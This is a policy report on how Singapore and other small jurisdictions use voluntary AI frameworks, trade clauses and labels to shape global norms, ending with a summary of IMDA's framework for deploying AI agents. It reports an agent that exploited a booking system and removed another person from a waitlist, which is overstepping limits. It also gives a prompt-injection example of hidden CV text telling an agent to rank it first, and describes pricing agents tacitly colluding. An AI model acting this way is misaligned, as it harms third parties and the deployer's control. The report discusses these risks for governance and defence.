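# How small jurisdictions use voluntary frameworks to shape global norms for AI agents

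## What are voluntary AI frameworks, and why do small governments write them?

A voluntary AI framework is a set of expectations that a government publishes about how organisations should build, test or use artificial intelligence. The framework itself carries no legal penalty for ignoring it. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, has written unusually many of them. Since January 2026 it has had one for AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. The government also hopes that other countries will read its work. Josephine Teo, who heads the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), said that Singapore's measures could "serve as a useful reference point" for other countries, according to the ministry's transcript, *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit* (2024).

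### AI agents

In general terms, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a browser, database or payment service, to reach a goal a user has set. If someone asks about a gym class, a chatbot will reply with text explaining how to book it, while an agent can open the booking site, log in, pick a time and reserve the place. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes the country's main AI frameworks. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA acknowledges that experts have no agreed definition of an agent, but it settles on much the same features.

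Most agents now in use are built around a language model, the same kind of model that powers a chatbot. Developers connect the model to tools that let it do things such as change a customer record or make a payment. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own route to the goal. An agent that can only read a timetable has a small action-space, however freely it plans. If it can also edit bookings, it may do damage even under fairly detailed instructions.

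The gym class example is a real case. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was asked to book a class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have missed this.

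### Voluntary frameworks and binding law

Binding law consists of statutes and regulations that an authority can enforce with penalties. Under Singapore's data protection law, for example, the privacy regulator imposed penalties totalling S$1 million over a breach at the health group SingHealth, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. Singapore has no comparable statute for AI in general.

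Lawyers call voluntary frameworks soft law. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, borrow a definition from other Singapore scholars: a rule that "has no legally binding force but which is intended to influence conduct". They set out a spectrum that runs from industry self-regulation through co-regulation and "quasi-regulation" to direct regulation, and place Singapore at quasi-regulation, where a government presses businesses to comply without making a formal rule. Because soft law is meant to influence conduct, a framework that changed nobody's conduct would have failed. Ordinary law still applies alongside a voluntary framework, and Allen and colleagues point out that a person who suffers injury or financial loss through an AI system can still sue in tort or contract.

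Voluntary instruments take several forms, for different purposes. The simplest is guidance, a document that recommends practices. In July 2026, for instance, IMDA published guidelines on what companies should tell the public about their chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority adopted transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) records these guidelines as a voluntary framework. A testing kit turns recommendations into procedures, sometimes with software. Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests of an AI system with checks on how the organisation runs it, according to IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024).

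A sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies try out a system or a test with official support. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies that use AI with specialist testers. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, the application must be in live use or on its way there, testing lasts up to three months, and a published case study or report follows. Each project must also add something new to what the authorities know. The sandbox grew out of a pilot that began in February 2025 and had matched 17 companies with 16 testers by May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox overview*.

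Accreditation formally recognises a testing firm as competent. In Singapore's programme, it lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, as Ng explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It does not certify the systems the firm tests, and an accredited tester may well find a client's agent unsafe. A label, by contrast, applies to the product, like the energy rating on a refrigerator, and lets a buyer compare products without reading a test report.

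A technical standard is a specification that experts and national delegations agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards are also voluntary until a contract or law refers to them. Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI through benchmarking, which scores a system on set tasks, and red teaming, which deliberately attacks it to find flaws. The draft draws on Singapore's own testing kits, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

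### Singapore's institutions and their output

The three most important bodies are MDDI, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. MDDI sets policy and answers questions in parliament. IMDA, the agency under it, describes itself in the *AI Playbook for Small States* as having three roles: developing the digital economy, regulating it, and working to include people it might leave behind. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops testing tools with companies and accredits testers. Other authorities write guidance for their own fields. For example, the Cyber Security Agency released an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2025, as Computer Weekly reported.

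IMDA says its combination of roles is an advantage because it can weigh safety and growth together. It also means that IMDA writes Singapore's guidance for AI companies while having a duty to help the same industry grow.

| Date | Instrument | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Model AI Governance Framework | First general guidance for organisations using AI |
| January 2020 | Model framework, second edition | Same guidance with real-world cases |
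| May 2022 | AI Verify | Testing kit for traditional AI |
| June 2023 | AI Verify Foundation | Body that develops testing tools with industry |
| May 2024 | Model framework for generative AI | Guidance in nine areas |
| By September 2024 | Project Moonshot | Testing kit for language models |
| September 2024 | AI Playbook for Small States | Shared advice, compiled with Rwanda |
| July 2025 | Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Permanent successor to the February 2025 pilot |
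| October 2025 | Addendum on securing agentic AI | Cyber Security Agency guidance |
| January 2026 | Model framework for agentic AI, version 1.0 | Guidance for organisations deploying agents |
| January 2026 | Starter kit for language-model applications | Testing kit for chatbots and similar products |
| May 2026 | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Recognition for competent testing firms |
| May 2026 | Agent framework, version 1.5 | Revision after feedback from over 60 companies |
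| July 2026 | Chatbot transparency guidelines | Guidance on what to disclose to the public |
| October 2026 | Starter kit for agentic systems | Testing kit for AI agents |

Sources disagree on two of these dates. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the original model framework to 2020, which is the year of its second edition. *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025), a report for the Dutch government, dates the first edition to 2019. The website *Singapore: The Improbable Nation* dates Project Moonshot to October 2024, but IMDA had already described it in the Playbook that September.

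### What counts as small

A small jurisdiction is a state or self-governing territory with roughly ten million people or fewer, whose home market is too small to force foreign companies to change their products. The population figure is the usual rule of thumb for the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded in 1992. *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 108 members and describes shared vulnerabilities, but gives no population limit. Rwanda, which compiled the Playbook with Singapore, has around 14 million people, and Cambodia and Zambia, which contributed to it, have more.

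Singapore, New Zealand (about five million) and Hong Kong (about seven and a half million) are well under the population limit. Hong Kong cannot join a forum of states but makes its own rules for technology, which is why this report uses the word "jurisdiction". Switzerland, at about nine million, is just under the limit, while Israel and the United Arab Emirates are at or slightly over it. Estonia and Malta have very small populations, but their position is quite different from Singapore's because they belong to the European Union's single market of about 450 million people and share its binding AI rules.

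### Why guidance and not a statute

When Singapore asked members of the Forum's digital group about their difficulties with AI, they named a lack of money, data and expertise, and home markets too small to give them much say in how the technology develops. IMDA lists these as obstacles to developing AI, not as arguments against legislation, but a small market is also a reason a state might avoid legislating. A foreign company that faces expensive legal duties in a market of six million can stay away, and its absence hurts the small state more than it hurts the company.

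A regulator that enforces an AI statute also needs staff who can examine a system and defend their findings in court. The Playbook acknowledges that officials in small states still have to build their understanding of AI policy. One option it gives them is to rely first on existing laws, such as those on personal data, see whether these are adequate, and add industry guidelines for issues specific to AI. Guidance also lets a small agency learn from companies. Chee reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on its agent testing kit.

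Those companies are foreign, and so are the developers of most advanced models. New Zealand's government accepts that it will not build its own, and the minister believes the country can lead on responsible frameworks instead (Mace, *Govt's 'light touch' AI strategy aims to boost private investment*, 2025). Singapore's parliament discussed the country's dependence in July 2026, after a US order barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. MDDI (2026) replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to the most advanced systems, and that Singapore would spread its risk across several providers. Minister Josephine Teo had earlier described Singapore as a "trusted node", a place where other countries will allow their best technology because they do not expect it to be misused (MDDI, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, 2026). She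 did not give this as a reason for soft law, but Allen and colleagues judge that Singapore's soft-law approach comes partly, and possibly largely, from its attempt to steer between the United States and China.

Another reason to write a voluntary framework is to attract investment. Allen and colleagues read the 2019 framework, which Singapore launched at the World Economic Forum, as an announcement that the country was open for business and would insist on some minimum standards. New Zealand makes the commercial case more plainly. Its strategy promises light-touch rules based on existing law, and the OECD's *New Zealand created its AI Strategy and Guidance products* presents the resulting clarity as a way to reduce uncertainty for businesses and appeal to investors.

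The reason Singapore's ministers give most often for voluntary frameworks is that they are uncertain what works. When launching AI Verify in 2022, Teo said that writing rules without understanding the technology would put the government in "a very difficult position", and compared lawmaking to adding building blocks as they become available. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts foreign investors, republished a report of these remarks as *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022). In July 2026, Teo made the same argument about agents, saying that their errors and risks are "honestly not completely well understood", as quoted in Young's *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (2026).

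This is probably the best of the stated reasons, but it has little to do with size, since large countries face the same uncertainty. It also supports delaying legislation rather than ruling it out. In a February reply on whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks, MDDI (2026) said it would update its policies as standards and safeguards matured. In July, MDDI (2026) went a little further, writing that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy. On that account, guidance partly helps regulators find out what a rule should contain.

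Singapore can also legislate quickly when it wants to. In October 2024, its parliament made it a crime to publish fabricated depictions of candidates during elections. So a lack of lawmaking capacity does not explain why Singapore has no general AI statute, though it might in poorer small states.

Critics offer a less flattering explanation, that these governments do not want to burden industry. Victoria University of Wellington's *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025), an academic commentary, interpreted New Zealand's strategy as a message that government would not get in the way of business. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, found that business was enthusiastic, while other critics called the plan "worryingly light" on ethics. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a broader criticism of Singapore, arguing that soft regulation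 is a decision to let private companies build most of the infrastructure, and so is not neutral. The essay adds that Singapore owes much of its own place in the AI economy to state planning and public money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that innovation needs protection from government.

The critics are right that choosing guidance benefits some groups and harms others, and New Zealand's government is fairly open about wanting to please investors. But a government can want this and also be truly unsure about agents, and it may well act on both. The two motives would lead to different policies only where officials knew what rule they wanted and industry opposed it. Singapore's election law is a weak test of these motives, because it restricts people who publish fakes about candidates and requires little of the companies Singapore hopes to attract.

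## How can a small jurisdiction influence rules beyond its borders?

The best-known way for a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad is through the size of its market. Foreign companies follow European Union rules because they want European customers, and many then apply the same rules everywhere else. A small jurisdiction cannot count on market size, so it has to persuade other governments and companies, or make its own text the easiest one for them to use.

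### Market power and the Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), which gave the European case its name, argued that the EU can spread its rules without treaties or the cooperation of other states. Suppose the EU bans a chemical in toys. A toy maker must then remove the chemical from the toys it sells there. If running two production lines costs more than running one, the maker will remove it worldwide, including from toys sold in Brazil, even if Brazil has no such rule. Having paid for the change, the maker may also ask its own government to impose the rule on domestic competitors.

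Bradford sets five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread beyond its borders. The jurisdiction needs a large market and regulatory capacity, meaning agencies with the staff and powers to enforce rules. It has to want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the laxer ones. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away. According to the law journal Revue Européenne du Droit, capital can leave a country with burdensome rules, but consumers stay, and companies must follow the rules where those consumers live. Finally, the product or conduct must be hard to divide, so that a separate version for each market costs more than a single global one.

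Singapore fails the first condition, market size. In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford attributed the EU's strength to its hundreds of millions of relatively wealthy consumers and said that few companies could afford to stop trading with Europe. Singapore's market is far smaller, and most companies could afford to leave it. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation. Manufacturers have much less reason to pay for briefings on Singapore's voluntary guidance.

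The other conditions are less clear-cut. Singapore has capable regulators and could write strict rules for AI. Whether AI agents are divisible depends on which part of the agent a rule covers. Retraining a large model for one country would be expensive, so companies might apply a rule about the model itself everywhere. But the company that deploys an agent decides which tools it may use and when a person must approve an action, and can set these differently in each country. Singapore's agent framework is addressed mainly to those companies. So even if Singapore were a much larger market, firms might follow its guidance on agents there and ignore it elsewhere.

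### How norms spread by persuasion

Political scientists have a different account of how standards of behaviour spread, one that gives small states more room for influence. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. It describes three stages: a norm emerges, it spreads in a "cascade", and eventually people take it for granted.

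Somebody must persuade others that current practice is wrong before a new norm can emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink call this person or organisation a norm entrepreneur. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who experienced the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. He had to change the minds of commanders, who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. He also needed an organisation to work from, and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Then he needed governments to sign up, which they did in the first Geneva Convention.

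Once enough states have accepted a norm, others follow even without domestic pressure, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. The entrepreneur's work then shifts from persuading states to keeping pressure on them. The Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicised them. In the last stage, there is little left to campaign for, and professional training and habit keep the norm in place. Doctors, for example, learn their profession's values while learning how to treat patients. If AI testing becomes a profession, whoever writes its training and entry requirements could similarly influence what testers value.

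A country does not have to be powerful to start a norm. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt women's suffrage, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. The norm spread slowly at first, with twenty countries adopting it in the eighty-odd years to 1930 and about 48 more in the next twenty.

A small jurisdiction may still need powerful countries to help establish a norm globally. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely spreads quickly before a third of all states have adopted it. They also call some states "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. About 60 states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, joined in the middle of the year, and by December 124 states supported the ban, although the United States refused. For AI agents, the critical states are probably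 the United States and China, where the developers of most leading models are based. A hundred small states could endorse a testing norm without much effect on those developers.

There are other reasons for caution in applying the theory to Singapore. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never gain wide support and that nobody can predict which will. They also report an argument that norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. A norm about how often a company should retest its booking agent has much less emotional appeal. And the norm entrepreneurs they describe acted mostly from empathy or conviction, whereas Singapore has a commercial interest in the norms it promotes, and other governments can see that.

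### The routes open to a small state

The simplest way for a small jurisdiction to influence rules elsewhere is to publish first. An official who has to write guidance on a new technology will look for an existing text, and if there is only one detailed government document, the official is likely to start from its definitions and headings. Singapore has designed some texts to be copied. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which it signed with Chile and New Zealand in June 2020, consists of modules that other governments can copy into their own agreements, according to Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*. Other countries can also join DEPA. But a larger government may soon publish a different text, and officials will then copy that instead.

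A small state can also bring rivals together, since it threatens neither of them. Fulcrum's *Singapore's Trade Agreements Show How Small States Shape Global Legal Norms*, a 2026 commentary, says that Singapore presents itself as a "neutral facilitator". RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Singapore hosts Google, Amazon and Microsoft as well as Alibaba and Huawei. A meeting's host usually proposes the agenda and often the first draft. Participants who have negotiated changes to that draft are more likely to defend it at home. But a text that rivals can all sign may be too vague to require much of them.

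Free tools exert influence less visibly. A testing kit has to define what counts as a failure and how to measure it, and anyone who runs the kit accepts those definitions, at least while using it. Free kits appeal most to governments and companies that cannot afford to develop their own tests. Jones and colleagues treat AI Verify, a 2022 testing kit from Singapore, as part of Singapore's effort to shape the global agenda on AI. Download counts would be poor evidence of success, though, because people try free software and abandon it.

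Multinational companies can carry a practice from one country to another. A bank that redesigns its approval process for agents in Singapore may find it convenient to use the same process in London. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that the original change is voluntary, so the company needs some other reason to make it, such as a customer who asks for test results. The company can also drop the practice whenever it likes. A jurisdiction's influence is hard to establish when a company helps write the guidance it follows, because the idea may have come from the company. This could be true of the firms that IMDA consulted on its agent testing kit.

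Technical standards take longer to develop but may last longer. A country writes a national standard, proposes it as an international project, supplies an editor and a first draft, and answers comments from other countries' experts until enough of them approve it. Each member country has one vote at ISO, so Singapore's counts as much as China's. Buyers and lawmakers who later refer to the standard may not know who drafted it.

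Singapore's last route to influence is to put clauses into trade agreements. It agrees on new wording with a willing partner, which may reuse it with a third country. If enough agreements contain the wording, negotiators in larger forums begin to treat it as normal. Researchers can follow this route more closely than the others because treaties are public and dated.

### What the trade agreements show

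In *World Trade Review*, Jones and colleagues compared 12 agreements with extensive digital provisions, signed between March 2018 and January 2023, on 34 issues. For each issue, an agreement scored zero if it had no clause, one if the clause was only aspirational (such as "shall endeavour to"), two if it was binding but vague, three if it set specific obligations, and four if those obligations were also extensive and detailed. The researchers added stars for exceptions that gave governments more freedom. All three coded the agreements separately before settling their differences.

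The United States led three of the agreements and used them to protect its technology companies' access to foreign markets. The later agreements kept many of the rules from those three but also covered 14 new issues, including digital identity, electronic invoicing and AI governance. Singapore was a party to every agreement that introduced one of these issues. Twelve first appeared in DEPA or in Singapore's agreement with Australia two months later, and the other two in its 2022 agreement with Britain.

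AI governance scores zero in all three US-led agreements. It appears in six later ones, which Jones and colleagues call "Singapore-led", but never scores above two. So no government took on a specific AI duty that another could easily accuse it of breaching. The scores involve some judgement. For instance, the researchers say the AI clause in the Singapore–UK agreement contains substantive obligations, yet they score it as one.

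Jones and colleagues give a practical reason for the soft wording, based partly on an interview with two Singaporean negotiators. Governments had not yet worked out what good domestic rules looked like, so they agreed to talk and cooperate, hoping that firmer common rules would follow. Source code clauses show what can go wrong with firm rules. US-led agreements stop governments from demanding access to a company's code as a condition of doing business, and Jones and colleagues argue that the exceptions leave too little room for rules on algorithmic transparency. In 2021, New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal found that one such clause breached the country's founding treaty with the Māori. New Zealand has since kept these clauses out of its agreements.

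The best evidence of influence is that Singapore's partners used the new topics in agreements without it. Two of the six "Singapore-led" agreements, Australia–UK and New Zealand–UK, do not include Singapore. South Korea had joined DEPA by the end of 2023, and China and Canada had applied to join. China had also proposed text on electronic payments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that resembled DEPA's. However, the EU's agreement with Britain and a large Asian agreement that includes China left out most of the innovations, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the innovations were not yet global norms.

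In March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted interim commitments on electronic commerce, with binding rules on matters such as electronic signatures and invoices. Fulcrum finds similar language and topics in Singapore's earlier agreements. Singapore led the negotiations with Australia and Japan, which helps explain the similarity. The deal lacks the backing of two of the countries whose agreement would matter most. The Straits Times, in *Singapore, 65 other WTO members introduce first set of global digital trade*, reported that India had helped to block its adoption by the whole organisation and that the United States had not signed up.

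### A precedent: the cybersecurity label

Trade clauses loosely bind governments. Singapore's label for internet-connected devices is a closer precedent for its work on agents because it began as a mostly voluntary scheme for companies. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched the label in 2020, first for Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs and then for products such as cameras, door locks and lights. The agency waived application fees for the first year, according to its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025).

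A device earns between one and four asterisks. The first level requires that the device have no universal default password and that the maker provide software updates and a way to report flaws. The second adds all the mandatory requirements of a European standard, EN 303 645. At the third level, an independent laboratory examines the software, and at the fourth, the laboratory tries to break into the device. The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which must have at least the first level to be sold for use in Singapore.

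| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2020 | Launch of the label |
| 21 January 2021 | Extension to all consumer smart devices |
| 6 October 2021 | Recognition deal with Finland; announcement of Singapore's national standard, TR 91 |
| 20 October 2022 | Recognition deal with Germany |
| 19 March 2024 | Deal with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body |
| 16 October 2024 | Deal with South Korea and a further one with Germany |
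| 31 July 2025 | Finland closes its own label; the deal ends the next day |
| 17 October 2025 | Publication of the international standard ISO/IEC 27404 |
| 22 October 2025 | Deal with Britain, effective 1 January 2026 |
| 18 March 2026 | Deal with Japan, effective 1 June 2026 |

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's label in place of some or all of its own checks. In *CSA Pushes Ahead with Efforts to Improve IOT Security* (2021), Singapore's Cyber Security Agency described its agreement with Finland as a way to spare manufacturers from repeating tests. Such agreements vary considerably in strength. Under the one with Japan, a manufacturer with a Singapore label must still supply extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements, according to the agency's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. Recognition can also lapse easily when the partner changes its policy, as Finland's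 case shows.

The British deal goes furthest, because Britain has a statute on device security. The agency's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) states that Britain will treat a device with any level of the Singapore label as compliant with that law. A voluntary label in one country can thus satisfy a legal duty in another. But Britain had already passed its law and did not take the rules from Singapore. The law's three requirements happen to match the label's first level.

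Singapore's contribution to the international standard is easier to trace. It turned the label into TR 91 and took the idea to ISO. IsecT, a consultancy that tracks information security standards, describes TR 91 as the "donor content" for ISO/IEC 27404, which then went through editorial changes. But the technical baseline was largely European. An official from the agency told Cybersecurity Magazine that Singapore had taken the controls in EN 303 645 and distributed them across its levels. Singapore mainly added a way of organising and labelling other people's requirements. The final standard also includes examples of labels without levels, so countries can follow it without copying Singapore's design.

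The same official called two-country deals a short-term solution, since each new scheme multiplies the number of deals needed. So Singapore has also convened a group of eleven countries to work on common requirements. The agency's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) lists Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada among the members, but not the United States or China.

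Agents will be harder to label than devices. A laboratory can check whether a camera has a default password and expect the same result next month. An agent may handle a request correctly nine times and fail on the tenth, so a tester has to estimate how often it fails and under which conditions. Its behaviour can also change when the developer updates the model or the company that deploys it connects a new tool. A smart lock has one manufacturer who can apply for the label, whereas an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's permissions. Singapore could build its device label on a European baseline, but agents have no equally settled one. Even with the European baseline, the device label took five years to become an international standard.

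### A ladder of evidence

Calling a framework "influential" can mean very different things. The evidence for influence can be separated into four kinds, listed here from the easiest to obtain to the most consequential.

| Rung | What counts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A foreign government, company or standards body names the framework | Courtesy, or a long list of references |
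| Copied text | Its wording, categories or tests reappear in another document | Both drew on an older source |
| Changed practice | Companies build, test or restrict a product differently because of it | They already worked that way |
| Absorption into binding rules | A law requires what the framework recommends, or accepts compliance with it | The law came first, or would have come anyway |

Citations are weak evidence of a framework's influence, though a company that explains why it departs from Singapore's guidance provides better evidence than one that lists the guidance in a footnote. In a similar case, Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea, which showed that it recognised a norm against them. A crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of two frameworks, shows that they overlap, but not that one changed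 the other.

A framework need not go through these stages in order. A government can copy a text that no company follows, or companies can change their practice without any government noticing. The alternative explanations need to be considered at every stage, and comparing dates helps to test them. Similar wording in a later document suggests copying only if both documents contain something that earlier ones lack, such as the 14 new topics shared by the trade agreements.

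By these measures, the device label did well at getting its text copied, through the ISO standard. It also became part of binding rules, directly for routers in Singapore and in a limited way through Britain's acceptance of the label. There is less evidence that it changed what manufacturers do. By October 2025, the agency had awarded it to more than 800 products, including some from multinational companies such as Signify, formerly Philips Lighting, but some of those products may have met the requirements before anyone applied. The agency's official told Cybersecurity Magazine that it tracks whether products move up the levels and how many devices in Singapore are infected, which he or she put at about 2,700 for 2024. The agency cannot tell from a single count whether the label reduced infections. It would need to compare labelled devices with similar unlabelled ones, or the same products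 before and after their makers applied.

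## What does Singapore's framework ask of organisations that deploy AI agents?

Singapore's agent framework is guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. Josephine Teo launched version 1.0 at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI described it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May. It is 53 pages long, about twice the length of the original, partly because companies and government agencies contributed case studies.

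IMDA phrases most of the advice as steps organisations "should consider". It groups the advice into four dimensions: assessing and limiting the risks, making people accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly. These roughly follow the order of a project, but organisations may have to return to earlier ones. If monitoring finds something unusual after launch, the organisation should reassess the risk and perhaps tighten the agent's limits.

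Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applications, rank candidates, book interviews and send rejections. A recruiter can fix a wrongly booked interview in a minute, but a candidate whom the agent wrongly rejects may never find out about the mistake.

### How IMDA describes an agent

IMDA divides an agent into parts, each of which can fail in its own way. Besides the language model, an agent has instructions in ordinary language, which tell the model its role and limits, and sometimes memory, which holds information from earlier sessions or other sources. A chatbot may have all of these too, but in an agent the model can also plan the steps of a task and use tools to carry them out. Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. For example, Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools.

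Version 1.5 adds two components to this list: logging and monitoring, and controls such as access limits and human approvals. In version 1.0, IMDA recommended most of these as precautions. It now treats them as normal parts of an agent, so a company that buys an agent without a log has reason to ask why it lacks one.

An agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, depends mainly on its tools. Some agents work only in a sandbox, where they cannot affect other systems, while others can reach the company's internal records or outside services. A "computer use" agent has an especially large action-space because it clicks and types in a browser and can do almost anything a person could do there.

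Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people supervise it. IMDA uses a software engineering agent to show how autonomy differs from action-space. One version may search and read any file without approval, but cannot change files. Another has a larger action-space because it can modify files and browse the web, but less autonomy because it needs approval at each step.

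IMDA describes four levels of supervision, citing work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the recruitment agent.

| Level | What the person does | Recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | A recruiter checks each score before the agent saves it |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | A recruiter approves the shortlist and can redo the ranking |
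| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | A recruiter approves rejections and nothing else |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit later | A recruiter checks some rejections after the agent has sent them |

IMDA does not recommend one level for every agent. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them. A company can use different levels for different tasks, so the recruitment agent might book interviews freely but wait for approval before rejecting anyone.

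### What can go wrong

IMDA lists five types of harm. All of them could happen in recruitment.

| Type of harm | Recruitment example |
|---|---|
| Erroneous action | The agent invites a candidate on the wrong date |
| Unauthorised action | It sends a rejection that a recruiter should have approved |
| Biased or unfair action | It gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children |
| Data breach | It reveals one applicant's details to another |
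| Disruption to connected systems | It sends so many requests that the applicant database stops working |

Most of the underlying causes also occur in ordinary software and chatbots. A language model can "hallucinate", or make things up, which may lead an agent to call a tool that does not exist or give a real tool the wrong input. Attackers can also use prompt injection, planting instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a job applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first.

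IMDA warned briefly in version 1.0 that one agent's mistake could spread to others and that agents could interact in unexpected ways. Version 1.5 has a longer section on these risks. Agents act so quickly that people may notice a mistake only after it has caused harm. An invented stock figure, for instance, can lead to a series of wrong orders. A company may also lose track of how many agents it has, a problem IMDA calls "agent sprawl".

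Several agents can fail together even when each does its job properly. A customer service agent may offer refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude, a behaviour researchers have already studied in simpler pricing algorithms. Tests of a single agent would miss such problems. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still working out how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

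The framework's advice on the subject is mostly about agents inside one organisation. It recommends that they share less memory and exchange information in fixed formats instead of free text, so that stray instructions are less likely to pass between them. This does little about the pricing example, since neither company can inspect the other's agent. Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, similarly objected that version 1.0 left open how to handle risks that extend beyond a single organisation.

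### Assessing and limiting the risk

IMDA asks companies to estimate, before building or buying an agent, how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The harm is likely to be worse if the agent works in a field that tolerates few errors, accesses sensitive data or outside systems, or can make changes that are hard to undo. Harm is more likely if the agent has a lot of autonomy, a complicated task, or contact with untrusted material. Version 1.5 adds two factors that make harm more likely: a complex system, and a supplier's agent whose workings the company cannot see.

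Access to outside systems appears on both lists. An agent with web access may leak data or read a page that contains malicious instructions. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data could move through the system, a method called taint tracing. In recruitment, the CV is the obvious place to start, because the agent has to read text written by a stranger.

The framework gives no formula for combining the factors into a score. In version 1.5, IMDA adds that some tasks are unsuitable for agents and that ordinary software with a fixed sequence of steps may do them better. Sending a standard acknowledgement to every applicant is probably one such task.

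If the company goes ahead, it should follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the tools and data required for its task. The company can also make the agent follow a set procedure, and it needs a way to take the agent offline. A trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies shows why limiting data matters. An agent filling in applications for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details, and sometimes acted as if it had to use everything it had received.

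IMDA wants companies to be able to trace an agent's actions, just as they can usually tell from a login which employee opened a file. Each agent should have its own identity, which the company ties to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. Version 1.5 adds a central register of agents and their permissions, so that the company can spot and remove those it no longer needs.

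People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If a recruiter cannot see salary records, the recruiter's agent should not see them either. Version 1.5 adds that permissions should generally expire after a set time or session, and that an agent should not pass them on.

Existing identity systems make some of this difficult because they usually assume one user with fixed permissions. An agent may serve several people with different permissions or start other agents to help it. IMDA therefore presents its advice on identity as interim practice. The problem was still unresolved in November 2026, when the MP Tin Pei Ling raised a motion in parliament on national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, replied that Singapore was working with industry, regulators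 and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents.

### Making people accountable

The organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for what it does. IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what the company may use agents for and which data the agents may access. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams would attack them to find weaknesses. Employees who use the agents would follow company policy and report faults.

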